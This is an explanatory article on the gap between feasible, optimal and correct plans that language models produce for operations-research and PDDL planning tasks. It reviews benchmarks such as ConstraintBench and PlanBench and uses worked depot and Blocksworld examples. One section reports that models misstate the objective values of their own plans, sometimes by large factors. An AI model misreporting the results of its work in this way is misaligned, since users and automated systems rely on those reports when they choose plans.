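# Feasible but incorrect: why language-model plans need checks beyond constraint satisfaction

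## Feasible, optimal and correct plans

In a planning problem, someone must choose actions or quantities under a set of rules. Examples include deciding which depots to open, which nurse works which night, or in what order a robot stacks crates. Two fields supply most of the methods. Operations research expresses the decision as equations and inequalities, and a program then searches for the cheapest or most profitable answer. Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Both used to need a specialist to translate an ordinary description of the problem into a formal one. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do that translation or write the plan directly.

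People who receive such a plan usually check it against the rules, such as whether the load fits the truck or every shift has a nurse. A plan that passes may still cost far more than necessary, or break a rule that the customer stated but the checker never received. A small shipping problem shows the difference between these cases.

### Two depots

A firm has to ship 70 units as cheaply as possible. It may open depot A, depot B or both, on these terms:

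| Depot | Cost to open | Cost per unit | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3 | 60 |
| B | 150 | 1 | 80 |

A plan to ship all 70 units from A is *infeasible* because it breaks a constraint, since A can handle only 60. Opening both depots and sending 30 units from A and 40 from B is *feasible*, meaning that it satisfies every constraint in the formal statement of the problem. It costs 100 + 150 + 90 + 40 = 380. Opening B alone costs 150 + 70 = 220. That plan is *optimal*, meaning that it is feasible and no other feasible plan scores better on the objective (the quantity to minimise or maximise, here the total cost). Because A cannot handle all 70 units, every feasible plan must include the 150 cost of opening B. Shipping each unit costs at least 1, so none can cost less than 220.

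The *optimality gap* measures how much worse a feasible plan scores than the best one. Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026), in *ConstraintBench*, a benchmark in which LLMs answer optimisation problems directly, define it for a minimisation problem as

$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{f(x) - f(x^*)}{|f(x^*)|}$$

where $f(x)$ is the cost of the proposed plan and $f(x^*)$ the cost of the optimal one. For a maximisation problem the sign flips. The 380 plan has a gap of (380 − 220) / 220, or about 73%.

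That percentage is a share of the whole bill, so unavoidable costs make it smaller. If the firm also counted 1,000 of rent that it owes under any plan, the same 160 of waste would give a gap of 13%. Gaps from different problems are therefore hard to compare. The formula also makes sense only for feasible plans, since a plan that ignores a rule can cost less than the optimum.

Suppose the firm adds a sentence to its request saying that at most 50 units may come from B. The cheapest plan that follows this rule opens both depots, takes 50 units from B and 20 from A, and costs 360. A checker that tests only the two capacities will still accept shipping everything from B, which costs 220. A program that searches under the same rules as the checker will return that plan as optimal, even though it breaks the firm's request.

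A *formulation* is the variables, constraints and objective that someone uses to represent a problem described in words. It is *faithful* if it represents that problem without dropping, adding or changing anything. The checker's formulation was not faithful because it left out a rule, so even an optimal plan for it could be useless to the firm.

An answer is *correct* when it answers the task that was asked, to the standard the task sets. The 380 plan is not a correct answer to the firm's original request, which was for the cheapest plan. It would have been correct if the firm had asked for any plan under 400.

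No program can test correctness in this full sense, because the request exists only in words. Each benchmark instead tests against a *reference*, which is a solution, objective value or formulation treated as right. Tso and colleagues count a plan as optimal if it satisfies every constraint and comes within 0.1% of the reference cost. Benchmarks in which an LLM writes code for an optimisation program usually run the code and compare only the final value with the reference.

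A *verifier*, a program that checks a solution or formulation independently of the model that produced it, can also be less independent than it looks. *VeriSimpl* (2026) describes a method that simplifies a problem, has an LLM reason about the simpler version, and compares that reasoning with the results of running the formulation. In some failures, the LLM misread the request the same way both times, so the check passed a formulation of the wrong problem. The simplified questions also don't cover parts of a request that the formulation left out, such as "at most 50 units from B".

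### A right answer from a wrong formulation

We can write out the original two-depot problem (without the limit of 50) in full. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the units shipped from depots A and B, and let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be 1 if the corresponding depot opens and 0 if it stays shut.

$$\min \; 100y_A + 150y_B + 3x_A + x_B$$

$$x_A + x_B = 70, \quad x_A \le 60y_A, \quad x_B \le 80y_B, \quad x_A, x_B \ge 0, \quad y_A, y_B \in \{0,1\}$$

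The constraint $x_B \le 80y_B$ does two jobs: it caps B at 80 units, and it forbids shipping from B unless B is open. An LLM that leaves the line out entirely gets a total of 70, which looks odd enough to make someone investigate. An LLM that keeps the line but writes some very large number in place of 80 gets 220, the true optimum, although its formulation no longer contains B's capacity. Changing the demand shows the difference:

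| Units to ship | Faithful optimum | B's capacity missing | A's capacity missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| 90 | 360 | 240 | 360 |
| 140 | 510 | 290 | 510 |
| 150 | infeasible | 300 | 540 |

At 90 units, the firm has to open both depots and pay 360. The formulation without B's limit gives a cost of 240 for a plan that B cannot carry out. The formulation in the last column, which omits A's limit, gives the correct optimal cost for every demand up to 140, because at these prices the cheapest plan never needs A to ship more than 60 units. But it is still unfaithful. If A's price per unit later falls from 3 to 1, a demand of 70 units will all be sent through A, which can handle only 60, at a reported cost of 170, when the true optimum is still 220.

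This is why Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, argue that a word problem describes a family of problems. Each number in the text has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a unit cost, and a faithful formulation has to respond properly when that number changes. A test that uses one set of numbers checks only one member of the family. They prove that such tests cannot detect constraints that never bind (never limit the solution) on the tested data. The remedy is to choose more demanding data. One of their tests pushes a requirement towards infinity, which should make the problem infeasible. Either of the damaged depot formulations would fail this test, since each can ship any quantity.

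Li and Hai also tried their tests on formulations they had deliberately damaged. The tests caught 40.4% of the damaged formulations whose optimal value was still correct, while comparing optimal values would have caught none of them. Because the tests missed the rest, Li and Hai treat a failed test as proof of a fault but don't treat a passed test as proof that a formulation is correct.

Comparing optimal values can also reject a correct formulation. Suppose an LLM writes the depot costs in cents. Its program returns 22,000 instead of the reference value of 220, but it chooses the right plan. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, use a stricter and more sensible criterion: two formulations agree if they allow the same decisions and rank them in the same order. *OptArgus* (2026), which describes a system for detecting errors in LLM-written formulations, also treats a matching optimal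 value as too weak a criterion. The *ORSMT* criterion still only compares one formulation with another, so it misses any requirement that both the mathematics and the code omit.

### What an "optimal" status certifies

A *solver* is a program that searches for the best solution to a formulation and can often prove that none is better. The usual method for problems with yes-or-no decisions is branch and bound, and the depot problem is small enough to solve this way by hand.

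The solver first relaxes the problem by letting a depot be partly open for the same fraction of its price. Opening seven-eighths of B gives exactly 70 units of capacity and costs 131.25, plus 70 for shipping, for a total of 201.25. No real plan can cost less, because the relaxed problem also allows every real plan. The solver then splits the problem into two branches. If B stays shut, A's 60 units are too few, so that branch has no feasible plan. If B opens, the cheapest solution costs 220 and leaves A entirely shut. Neither depot is partly open, so this is a real plan. Neither branch can contain a cheaper one, so the solver stops.

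Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, works in this way with many refinements. Tso and colleagues explain that when Gurobi reports an optimal solution, it has mathematically proven that no feasible solution has a better objective value. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* adds that the status OPTIMAL holds "subject to tolerances", the small numerical errors that the solver permits. INFEASIBLE means that the solver has proved that no solution exists. TIME_LIMIT means only that the solver reached its time limit, and any plan found by then may or may not be the best. Code that prints the best plan so far without checking the status can present an unproven answer as optimal.

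All these guarantees concern the formulation that the solver received. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SLAI T-Rex*, a report on training LLMs for operations research, illustrate the point with three possible sites that serve three zones. Their data, with the sites renumbered, are these:

| Site | Cost to open | Capacity | Per unit to zone 1 | Per unit to zone 2 | Per unit to zone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
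| 1 | 120 | 100 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 95 | 65 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Demand | | | 40 | 35 | 25 |

They report that a program faithful to the problem has an optimum of 590, reached by opening sites 2 and 3. A program that omits the opening costs returns 315, and one that omits the capacities returns 565. All three programs can run without error and end with the status OPTIMAL.

The example is right about that, but its reference cost of 590 is too high. Opening sites 1 and 3 costs 200. Site 1 can serve zone 1 for 160, and site 3 can serve zones 2 and 3 for 175 and 50, using all of its capacity of 60, for a total of 585. The 590 plan is therefore feasible but not optimal, with a gap of a little under 1%. A program that models the problem correctly would return 585, and a strict comparison with 590 would mark it wrong.

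An unfaithful formulation can run and return a feasible solution, with no crash or solver contradiction to reveal the error. This is a *silent failure*, and experiments on retail planning problems have found it to be very common. Silent failures are also harder to repair. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SemOPT*, had an LLM write solver code for IndustryOR, a benchmark of industrial problems, and then let it review its own work three times. The reviews fixed 66.7% of the errors that execution exposed, and 21.4% of those where the code ran and returned a value but violated the intent of the problem.

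Value matching has the same weakness even when it is used to collect training examples for an error detector. Zhou and colleagues first sort running code by whether its value comes within one millionth of the reference. The depot program without B's capacity would be sorted with the good examples, because its value of 70 units matches the reference.

### Plans made of actions

Some tasks call for a sequence of steps where the depot problem called for quantities. Researchers commonly write these in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL task has two parts. The domain lists the possible actions, each with preconditions (what must be true before it) and effects (what it changes). The problem lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. An action for loading a parcel `?p` into a truck `?t` at a location `?l` might read:

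```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p ?t ?l)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?l) (at ?t ?l))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?l))))
```

Suppose there are similar actions for driving and unloading, a truck and a parcel start at a depot, and the goal is to have the parcel at a shop. Load, drive, unload is a *valid plan* because each action can be carried out in turn and the last one leaves the world in the goal state. A plan that first drives the empty truck to the shop and back is also valid, though it takes five actions instead of three. Validity is the planning version of feasibility, and it likewise doesn't limit waste. According to Linköping University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, the 2002 version of PDDL added the option of specifying a metric to optimise alongside the logical goal.

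Howey, Long and Fox (2004) first built VAL, the standard checker for such plans, for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. For a simple plan like the one above, VAL starts from the initial state and, for each action in turn, confirms that the preconditions hold and applies the effects. It then checks whether the final state meets the goal. VAL can also suggest how to fix a flawed plan. It does not look for a better plan, so a plan can pass without being optimal.

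VAL also cannot check whether the PDDL files state the right task. If the customer also wanted the truck back at the depot by evening, but nobody wrote that into the goal, a plan that leaves the truck at the shop is still valid. Howey and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that real goals may be "technical, political, ambiguous, prioritized, secretive or changeable" and that some cannot be expressed in any planning language.

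VAL may itself have bugs, so Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) built a validator for a fragment of PDDL and proved it correct with Isabelle/HOL, a system for machine-checked proofs. They believed it was the first formally verified plan validator, and its speed was competitive with VAL's. Their proof covers the step from the PDDL files to the verdict, but not the step from the customer's words to the files.

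### Three ways to use a language model

How much a check has to catch depends on whether the LLM is asked to write the solution itself, a program that searches for one, or a formulation for a solver. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes direct, tool-creating and tool-augmented optimisation. It attributes formal guarantees only to tool-augmented optimisation, where a solver finds the solution, and only if the formulation is correct.

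An LLM that gives the solution itself can make every kind of error. It may send 70 units from depot A, invent a depot C, choose the 380 plan, or overlook the limit of 50. It may also add up the costs wrongly. Tso and colleagues therefore check each constraint separately and recalculate the objective from the model's decisions, ignoring the total it reports. If the formulation is faithful and the optimum is proven, this verifier catches both constraint violations and suboptimal plans.

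A search program can contain the same misreadings and has bugs of its own. Its typical weakness is a shortcut, such as opening the depot with the lowest opening cost first, filling it, and then moving on to the next. This ships 60 units from A and 10 from B for 440, twice the optimum. The plan satisfies every constraint, and nothing in the output shows that a better one exists. Trying every combination would find the 220 plan, but it can take far too long on large problems, which makes shortcuts tempting.

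Once the problem is written as a formulation, a solver searches for the plan. If it returns the status OPTIMAL, the plan satisfies the formulation's constraints and, within tolerances, no other plan that satisfies them has a better objective value. This approach can still fail if the formulation mistranslates the original problem, the code crashes, the constraints contradict one another or the search runs out of time.

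*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares search programs with solver formulations on the same 100 combinatorial problems. The plain Python search programs of every model tested gave some feasible but suboptimal answers, while the solver-backed programs gave almost none. Most errors in the solver-backed code came from allowing solutions that the reference formulation rejects. Wang and colleagues examined the twelve problems that contributed most of these errors in one solver-backed setting and found that every case was a mistranslation of the problem text, which a solver does not detect.

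An LLM can also combine the two uses by writing a formulation and then adding restrictions of its own to speed up the search. Suppose it adds a constraint that the total cost must be at least 250, based on a guess that the firm will need both depots. This excludes the plan that costs 220, so the solver opens both depots, ships everything from B, and reports a cost of 320 as optimal.

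## Direct answers that meet every constraint but miss the optimum: ConstraintBench

A test can measure how much an LLM wastes when it writes a plan without a solver only if the optimum is known. ConstraintBench, which Tso and colleagues released in February 2026, has a proven optimum for each of its 200 tasks. It has 20 tasks from each of ten areas of operations research, including facility location, vehicle routing, shift scheduling and portfolio choice.

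In one task, the model must choose which parts centres to open for a network of car dealerships, and which centre serves each dealership, to minimise total cost. Each centre has a capacity and can serve only dealerships within 50 distance units. The scenario also adds its own rules. For example, one centre must stay open because of a contract, and two others cannot both operate.

An LLM agent wrote these scenarios, and Gurobi solved a formal version of each. Tso and colleagues discarded any task for which Gurobi could not prove an optimum within the time limit. They gave the six tested models the description and the required answer format, but not the formal version, and allowed one attempt.

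### How the verifier works

The verifier first parses the model's answer into decisions, such as which centres to open, and looks for basic faults like negative quantities or names that don't appear in the task. It then checks the constraints and records a message for each one the answer breaks. Finally, it recalculates the objective and compares it with Gurobi's optimum. In the two-depot problem, the 0.1% tolerance would allow a cost of up to 220.22, so only the plan costing 220 meets it.

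An answer counts as infeasible whether it breaks one constraint or all of them. Unreadable answers also count as infeasible. Of the 1,200 answers, 22 were unreadable, mostly because a model used its whole output limit on reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 13 of these, and excluding those 13 would raise its feasibility rate from 49.0% to 52.4%.

The results divide each model's 200 tasks as follows:

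| Model | Infeasible | Feasible but not optimal | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 35.0% | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0% | 43.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | 27.5% | 21.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49.5% | 38.0% | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 49.5% | 42.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.5% | 36.0% | 8.5% |

The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, produced feasible plans for 65.0% of tasks. More than half of its plans that passed the constraint check were suboptimal.

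### Is feasibility the main bottleneck?

Tso and colleagues conclude that feasibility, not optimality, is the main bottleneck. They note that over a third of the best model's answers break a constraint, while each model's feasible answers average 89% to 96% of the optimal objective value. But by the benchmark's own 0.1% standard, GPT-5.2-pro failed 70 tasks with infeasible answers and 69 with suboptimal ones. GPT-5.2 failed 72 with infeasible answers and 86 with suboptimal ones.

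The conclusion looks better at looser tolerances. Pooling the answers of all six models gives these counts:

| Tolerance | Infeasible | Feasible, outside tolerance | Feasible, within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 553 | 442 | 205 |
| 1% | 553 | 354 | 293 |
| 5% | 553 | 190 | 457 |

Infeasible answers make up about three-quarters of the failures at a 5% tolerance and 56% at 0.1%. Two domains, project planning and crew assignment, account for 229 of the 553 infeasible answers, because only 11 of their 240 answers were feasible. In the other eight domains, suboptimal answers outnumber infeasible ones by 434 to 324 at the 0.1% tolerance.

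Some of the infeasible answers may also stem more from the task's format than from poor planning. In project planning, the verifier judged every model's durations too short on nearly every task. Tso and colleagues attribute this to models misreading how durations work, but an unstated convention for counting weeks would produce the same pattern. A three-week job that starts in week 1 finishes in week 3 if the finishing week counts as a working week, and in week 4 if it doesn't. Their paper prints a sample prompt only for facility location, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

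Bin packing raises a similar doubt. The usual error there was a reference to a bin that does not exist, such as "b2-1", which the paper classes as hallucination. However, "b2-1" could equally be the model's label for the first copy of bin type b2. In that case the answer still breaks the required format, but we learn little from the error about whether the model can pack bins.

The high average quality of the feasible answers is weaker evidence than it looks. Each model's average covers only the tasks on which its answer was feasible, so infeasible answers can raise the average if they fall on tasks where the model's plans would have been worst. Vehicle routing has the largest median gap of any domain with more than one feasible answer, at 9.85%. Claude Opus 4.6, which has the highest average at 96.0%, gave feasible answers to only two of the 20 vehicle-routing tasks, while GPT-5.2 gave 16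 and averaged 93.8% overall.

### Why no facility-location answer was optimal

Facility location had the highest average feasibility of any domain, at 85.0%, and GPT-5.2-pro gave feasible answers to all 20 tasks. But none of the 102 feasible answers was optimal. Their median gap from the optimum was 9.41%, and the smallest was 0.80%. In production mix, where a firm decides how many units of each product to make, average feasibility was similar at 83.3%, but 68 of the 100 feasible answers were optimal and the median gap was 0.03%.

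Tso and colleagues suggest that models use reasonable rules of thumb for facility location, such as opening cheap facilities and assigning customers to nearby ones. In the paper's cost formula, however, the cost of serving a customer depends on the facility's price per unit, and distance only determines which facilities are within range. Assigning a customer to the nearest facility can therefore cost more than using a cheaper one further away. The choice of facilities also interacts with capacity, so improving a plan may mean changing several decisions at once. In production mix, the constraints are more independent of one another, according to the paper.

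Another possible cause is that the paper's formal version lets several facilities share one customer's demand, whereas the sample prompt requires exactly one centre to serve each dealership. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If Gurobi solved the version with sharing, its optimum could be cheaper than any plan the prompt allows.

In the two-depot example, suppose three customers need 30 units each, and each must be supplied by a single depot. Both depots must open, B can serve two of the customers and A the third, and the cost is 250 + 60 + 90 = 400. If customers could be supplied by both depots, B could ship 80 units and A 10, for 360. A verifier that used 360 as its reference would give the best permitted plan a gap of 11%, and would never count an answer that followed the single-depot rule as optimal.

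Sharing saves money only when a facility's capacity limits the plan, so the mismatch may affect many tasks or none. It also can't fully explain results like this, since none of the 50 feasible vehicle routing answers was optimal either. Still, the 0% for facility location isn't reliable evidence about the models until someone checks the reference.

The small sample adds some uncertainty. With 20 tasks per domain, one task moves a model's score by five percentage points, and a score of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The six models faced the same 20 tasks, so their 102 feasible answers are not 102 separate tests. Each model tried each task once, at a setting that makes its output nearly repeatable, so the scores don't show how good the best of several answers would be. They also don't show how well a model would do if it could run a solver. Tso and colleagues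 advise against relying on direct answers for most practical work, where formulating the problem and running a solver is more reliable.

### When a 5% gap matters

Changing the tolerance affects the domains very differently. These are the average shares of all tasks on which the six models gave a feasible answer within each tolerance:

| Domain | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production mix | 56.7% | 72.5% | 80.0% |
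| Job-shop scheduling | 34.2% | 34.2% | 53.3% |
| Bin packing | 14.2% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Facility location | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.3% |
| Vehicle routing | 0.0% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Results for job-shop scheduling and bin packing are the same at tolerances of 0.1% and 1%, probably because their objectives take only certain values. If the best packing uses ten bins, the next best uses eleven and has a gap of 10%, so both tolerances accept only the exact optimum. When the objective is a cost that can vary by pennies, a 1% tolerance can accept suboptimal plans that a 0.1% tolerance would reject. Benchmarks have not settled on one figure. *FrontierOR* (2026), which tests programs that LLMs write for large optimisation problems, uses 1%.

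Whether a 5% gap is acceptable depends on what the plan is for and how good the data is. A company that spends 10 million a year on deliveries would lose up to half a million, and if it earns a 5% margin over its costs, a 5% rise in those costs would wipe out its profit. A charity planning one afternoon's deliveries would hardly notice. When a demand forecast may be wrong by 10%, the optimal plan for the forecast may not be the cheapest for the actual demand, so closing the gap may save nothing. Forecast error is a weaker reason to accept the gap when choosing where to build a warehouse, because the firm will pay for that choice for years.

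A user also needs to know whether the gap is 5% or 40%, which a constraint check doesn't measure. Estimating the gap doesn't always require finding the exact optimum. In the original two-depot problem, the relaxed version showed that no plan can cost less than 201.25. A plan that costs 220 is therefore at most 9.3% above the optimum, even before anyone proves that it is the optimum. The 380 plan is 89% above the same bound, which is a good reason to look for a better plan.

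### Models that misstate their own costs

ConstraintBench also asked models to report the objective value of their plans. Each of the six models misstated it on 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks. The median error in these cases ranged from 3.8% for o4-mini to 20.9% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On one task, GPT-5.2-pro chose a correct assignment but reported an objective value 2.3 times the true one. Some of Gemini's largest errors came from confusing units, such as reporting a portfolio return of 105.7 instead of 0.1057.

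These errors matter most when an automated system uses the reported value to decide whether to accept a plan or keep improving it. If the system requests several plans and takes the one with the lowest reported cost, it will tend to pick plans whose costs the model has understated. A user can recalculate the value from the decisions and the cost formula, without a solver. However, the 380 plan would pass this check if its total were correctly reported as 380, because the check covers only the arithmetic, not whether a cheaper plan exists.

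### Turning quality into a constraint

Tso and colleagues are developing stricter constraint checks, which would use the optimum found by Gurobi to tighten a task's limits. A cost-minimising task might gain a budget of 1.15 times the optimal cost, and a profit-maximising task might require at least 0.93 times the optimal profit. The published results do not use this method.

In the two-depot problem, the budget would be 253. An ordinary constraint checker would then reject the 380 plan as infeasible, so a yes-or-no test would replace the comparison with the optimum. This suits a customer who wants a plan that is good enough.

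Adding a budget constraint doesn't replace the solver, since someone must find the optimum before setting the budget. A customer could instead base the budget on last year's bill, but that budget could be loose enough to allow wasteful plans or so tight that it rules out every plan. A budget of 1.15 times the optimum would still allow suboptimal plans. At least half of the feasible facility-location answers would fit within it, because their median gap was 9.41%. The budget would also make the benchmark's results harder to interpret, since it would reclassify plans with gaps above 15% from suboptimal to infeasible.

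An error in the formulation also affects the budget. If the formulation omits the firm's limit of 50 units from depot B, the budget is still 253. Every plan that respects the limit costs at least 360, so the tightened task rejects every plan the firm could use and still accepts the plan that ships everything from B.

### Training a model to answer directly, and repairing its answers

Another approach is to train a model to produce solutions and then correct the infeasible ones. In *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, on seven standard problems, first by having it imitate 500,000 solved examples of each. One problem was to find the shortest total distance for vehicles of limited capacity to serve a set of customers. After this stage of training, only 59% of the model's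 answers to that problem were feasible. Many of the others broke a limit only slightly, for example by overloading a vehicle.

Jiang and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for satisfying each constraint and for having a small gap. Feasibility on the delivery problem rose to 80%, while the mean gap grew from 6.02% to 8.27%. Most of that growth came from including instances that the model had previously failed to solve, the same selection effect that complicates the averages in ConstraintBench. Sampling eight answers and keeping the best feasible one raised feasibility to 100% and reduced the gap to 4.53%.

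Sampling still does not guarantee a feasible answer, and on one of the seven problems it reached only 94%. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that returns a feasible answer every time on the same seven problems. As the model writes, FALCON blocks any text that would break the answer format. A repair program written for each problem then fixes violated constraints. If a round trip misses a city, the program inserts the city where it adds the least distance. If a delivery route is overloaded, the program splits it in two by adding a return to the depot. FALCON generates between 8 and 64 answers per instance, stopping early if enough of them agree, and keeps the best.

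With this full procedure, FALCON's mean gap ranged from 0.84% to 6.98% across the problems. The largest gap was for job-shop scheduling, where every schedule was feasible but took about 7% longer than the reference on average. The references came from specialised solvers, some of which find very good solutions without proving them optimal.

Liu and colleagues also measured what happened when they removed the repair step:

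| Problem | Feasible without repair | Gap without repair | Feasible with repair | Gap with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest round trip | 94% | 0.89% | 100% | 0.92% |
| Deliveries with limited capacity | 85% | 3.41% | 100% | 3.52% |

Repair thus reduced solution quality only slightly on average. If the gaps without repair cover only the feasible answers, and repair left those answers unchanged, the repaired answers had mean gaps of about 1.4% and 4.1%. For a model trained only by imitation, adding repair lowered the mean gap on the delivery problem from 6.02% to 5.72%. Most of FALCON's solution quality comes from sources other than repair. Removing a later training stage, which teaches the model to prefer its best feasible answer over worse ones, left feasibility at 100% but raised the two gaps to 1.85% and 5.89%.

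Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much repair can add to the cost:

$$f(R(x)) \le f(x) + L\,\alpha\,v(x)$$

Here $x$ is the model's answer, $R(x)$ is the repaired version, $f$ is the cost and $v(x)$ is the size of the violation. The repair changes the plan by at most $\alpha$ per unit of violation, and the cost rises by at most $L$ per unit of change. Repairing a small violation should therefore raise the cost only slightly.

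That assumption about $L$ fails when costs jump. Suppose the firm with two depots must ship 61 units and a model sends them all from A, which can handle 60. Moving the excess unit to B requires opening B, which costs 150. The bound is also relative to the model's original answer, not the optimum. If the model sends 70 units from A, moving ten of them to B makes the plan feasible, but it costs 440, twice the optimum.

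The guarantee of feasibility depends on having a repair that always succeeds. Splitting an overloaded route works because the delivery problem allows any number of vehicles. With a fixed fleet, delivery times and a budget, finding any feasible plan may itself require a search. Some requests have no feasible plan, so no repair can succeed. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained to recognise such requests. On problems unlike its training data, it detected about 88% of the infeasible cases.

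### Later models, feedback and solvers

ConstraintBench tested models from early 2026 and earlier. In October, Guo and Bereyhi (2026) published further tests of direct answers in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*. They asked o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to divide a power budget among radio channels to maximise the total data rate. With one attempt, Gemini gave a feasible answer in over half of the instances up to about 170 channels, and in over a third up to 400. From 190 channels onwards, none of its answers was optimal, including those that passed the constraint check.

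These problems are much larger than the scale of about 20 variables that Peran and colleagues give for direct optimisation. But dividing power among channels is a textbook problem, and the prompt included a hint about what good solutions look like. On a less familiar problem with an equality constraint, Gemini's feasibility rate fell from 93.3% with 30 variables to 13.3% with 60, even with five attempts.

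Feedback from a checker helped Gemini meet the constraints. When Guo and Bereyhi let the model try the power problem up to five times and told it what was wrong each time, more than 90% of Gemini's answers were still feasible at 200 channels. Their procedure could also stop once an answer matched the known optimum, but an ordinary user would have to decide when to stop without knowing the optimum.

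Newer models that can run code do much better. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave gpt-5.6-sol, released in July 2026, a Python sandbox and fully specified problems in inventory control, queueing and product selection. When the model received one instance at a time, its solution came within 0.1% of the best published method, or beat it, on nearly every instance, including all 19 inventory and queueing instances for which Baek had the exact optimum. On six harder queueing networks without a known optimum, its costs averaged 5.5% below the best published ones, although it did worse on two of the six.

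The ConstraintBench scores are not a good guide to what current models can do with tools. But Baek's problems differ from ConstraintBench's, which have many scenario-specific rules, and both the model and the tools were different. A direct comparison would need the same tasks. Tso and colleagues are developing a version of ConstraintBench in which models can use Gurobi over several turns.

A solver can still return a suboptimal plan if it runs out of time. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* reports a comparison in which an LLM wrote the formulation and Gurobi had 60 seconds to solve it. Gurobi found a feasible solution for 54.6% of the solvable instances, with an average gap of 6.23% to the best known value.

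*OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared models reasoning only in text with models writing formulations for Gurobi, on problems of increasing size. Text-only reasoning became severely limited as problems grew, while accuracy with Gurobi stayed high or fell only slightly. The paper identifies writing the constraints correctly as the main remaining difficulty.

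## Valid plans and shortest plans in Blocksworld

A plan made up of a sequence of actions is wasteful when it includes unnecessary steps. Researchers often study such plans with a toy problem called Blocksworld, in which a robot arm has to rearrange towers of blocks on a table to match a stated goal. The arm holds one block at a time and can lift a block only when nothing is on top of it. It can put the block on the table or on another uncovered block. Moving a block therefore takes two actions, lifting it and putting it down.

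Suppose the goal is to have block Y on top of block X. X is in the middle of a tower, with three blocks above it and two below. Y is in another tower, with one block above it and two below. All of these plans reach the goal:

| Plan | Actions |
|---|---|
| Move the four covering blocks to the table, then move Y straight onto X | 10 |
| Do the same, but set Y on the table before stacking it on X | 12 |
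| Take both towers apart completely, then stack Y on X | 18 |

No plan can take fewer than ten actions, because the four covering blocks and Y each have to move at least once. The 12-action plan is 20% longer than necessary and the 18-action plan 80% longer. VAL accepts all three, so a benchmark that only counts valid plans gives them the same score.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared LLMs with classical planners, which are search programs for tasks written in PDDL. They read the reasoning of Google's Gemini models and found that it often put every Blocksworld block on the table before building the goal. Their benchmark accepts any valid plan, so this habit doesn't lower the score. On this benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks from eight domains, and the best classical planner solved 234. These totals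 don't show how many unnecessary steps either took.

### Early results

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tested validity and optimality separately on 600 small Blocksworld tasks. In the validity test, any valid plan passes. In the optimality test, each action has a cost, the model is told to minimize the total, and only plans that do so pass. In an updated version of the benchmark, GPT-4 passed the validity test on 206 tasks and the optimality test on 198. Because the two tests used different prompts and therefore produced different plans, the similar totals don't mean that nearly all of GPT-4's valid plans were optimal.

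A sample answer in the paper shows that the validity test accepts plans that are longer than necessary. The goal is to put an orange block on top of a red one. At the start, a yellow block is on the orange one, and the red block is on a blue one. Moving yellow to the table and then orange onto red takes only four actions. GPT-4 also moved the red block to the table first, using six actions in total, and the checker recorded a success.

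*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported a large improvement on PlanBench with OpenAI's o1 models, which generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but found o1 "still far from saturating it". *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) checked plans for unnecessary steps as well as validity. All ten of o1-preview's Blocksworld plans were valid, but one contained an unnecessary step. In a domain where robots carry objects between rooms, nine of its ten plans were valid, and two of those were longer than necessary.

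According to that study's abstract, o1-preview "often generates suboptimal solutions with redundant actions". The evidence for "often" is three plans out of 19, because the study could compare the model's valid plans with an optimum in only these two domains.

### Four series of growing problems

Larger problems give a model more chances to waste steps, but the shortest plan also becomes harder to compute. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a Google DeepMind study from April 2026, got around this by building problems whose shortest plan follows from a formula. Each problem has some *target* blocks, which the goal mentions, hidden among many others. With more than one target, the goal is to stack them in a given order. The study has four series:

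| Series | Target blocks | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| High Towers | One | Height of the 12 towers, from 8 to almost 1,000 blocks |
| Harvest | One in each tower | Number of towers, from 4 to over 200 |
| Interleaved Harvest | Two in each tower | Number of towers, from 2 to 100 |
| Grand Challenge | From 2 to 21 | Number of towers, their height and the number of targets |

Gemini 3 Pro received the PDDL files and one solved example. The files list the facts in shuffled order ("b34 is on b3", "b6 is clear"), so the model first has to work out which blocks form a tower. Bohnet and colleagues then ran VAL on each plan and compared the length of the valid ones with the optimum:

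$$C = \sum_{b \in T} 2\cdot\text{depth}(b) + 2(|T| - 1)$$

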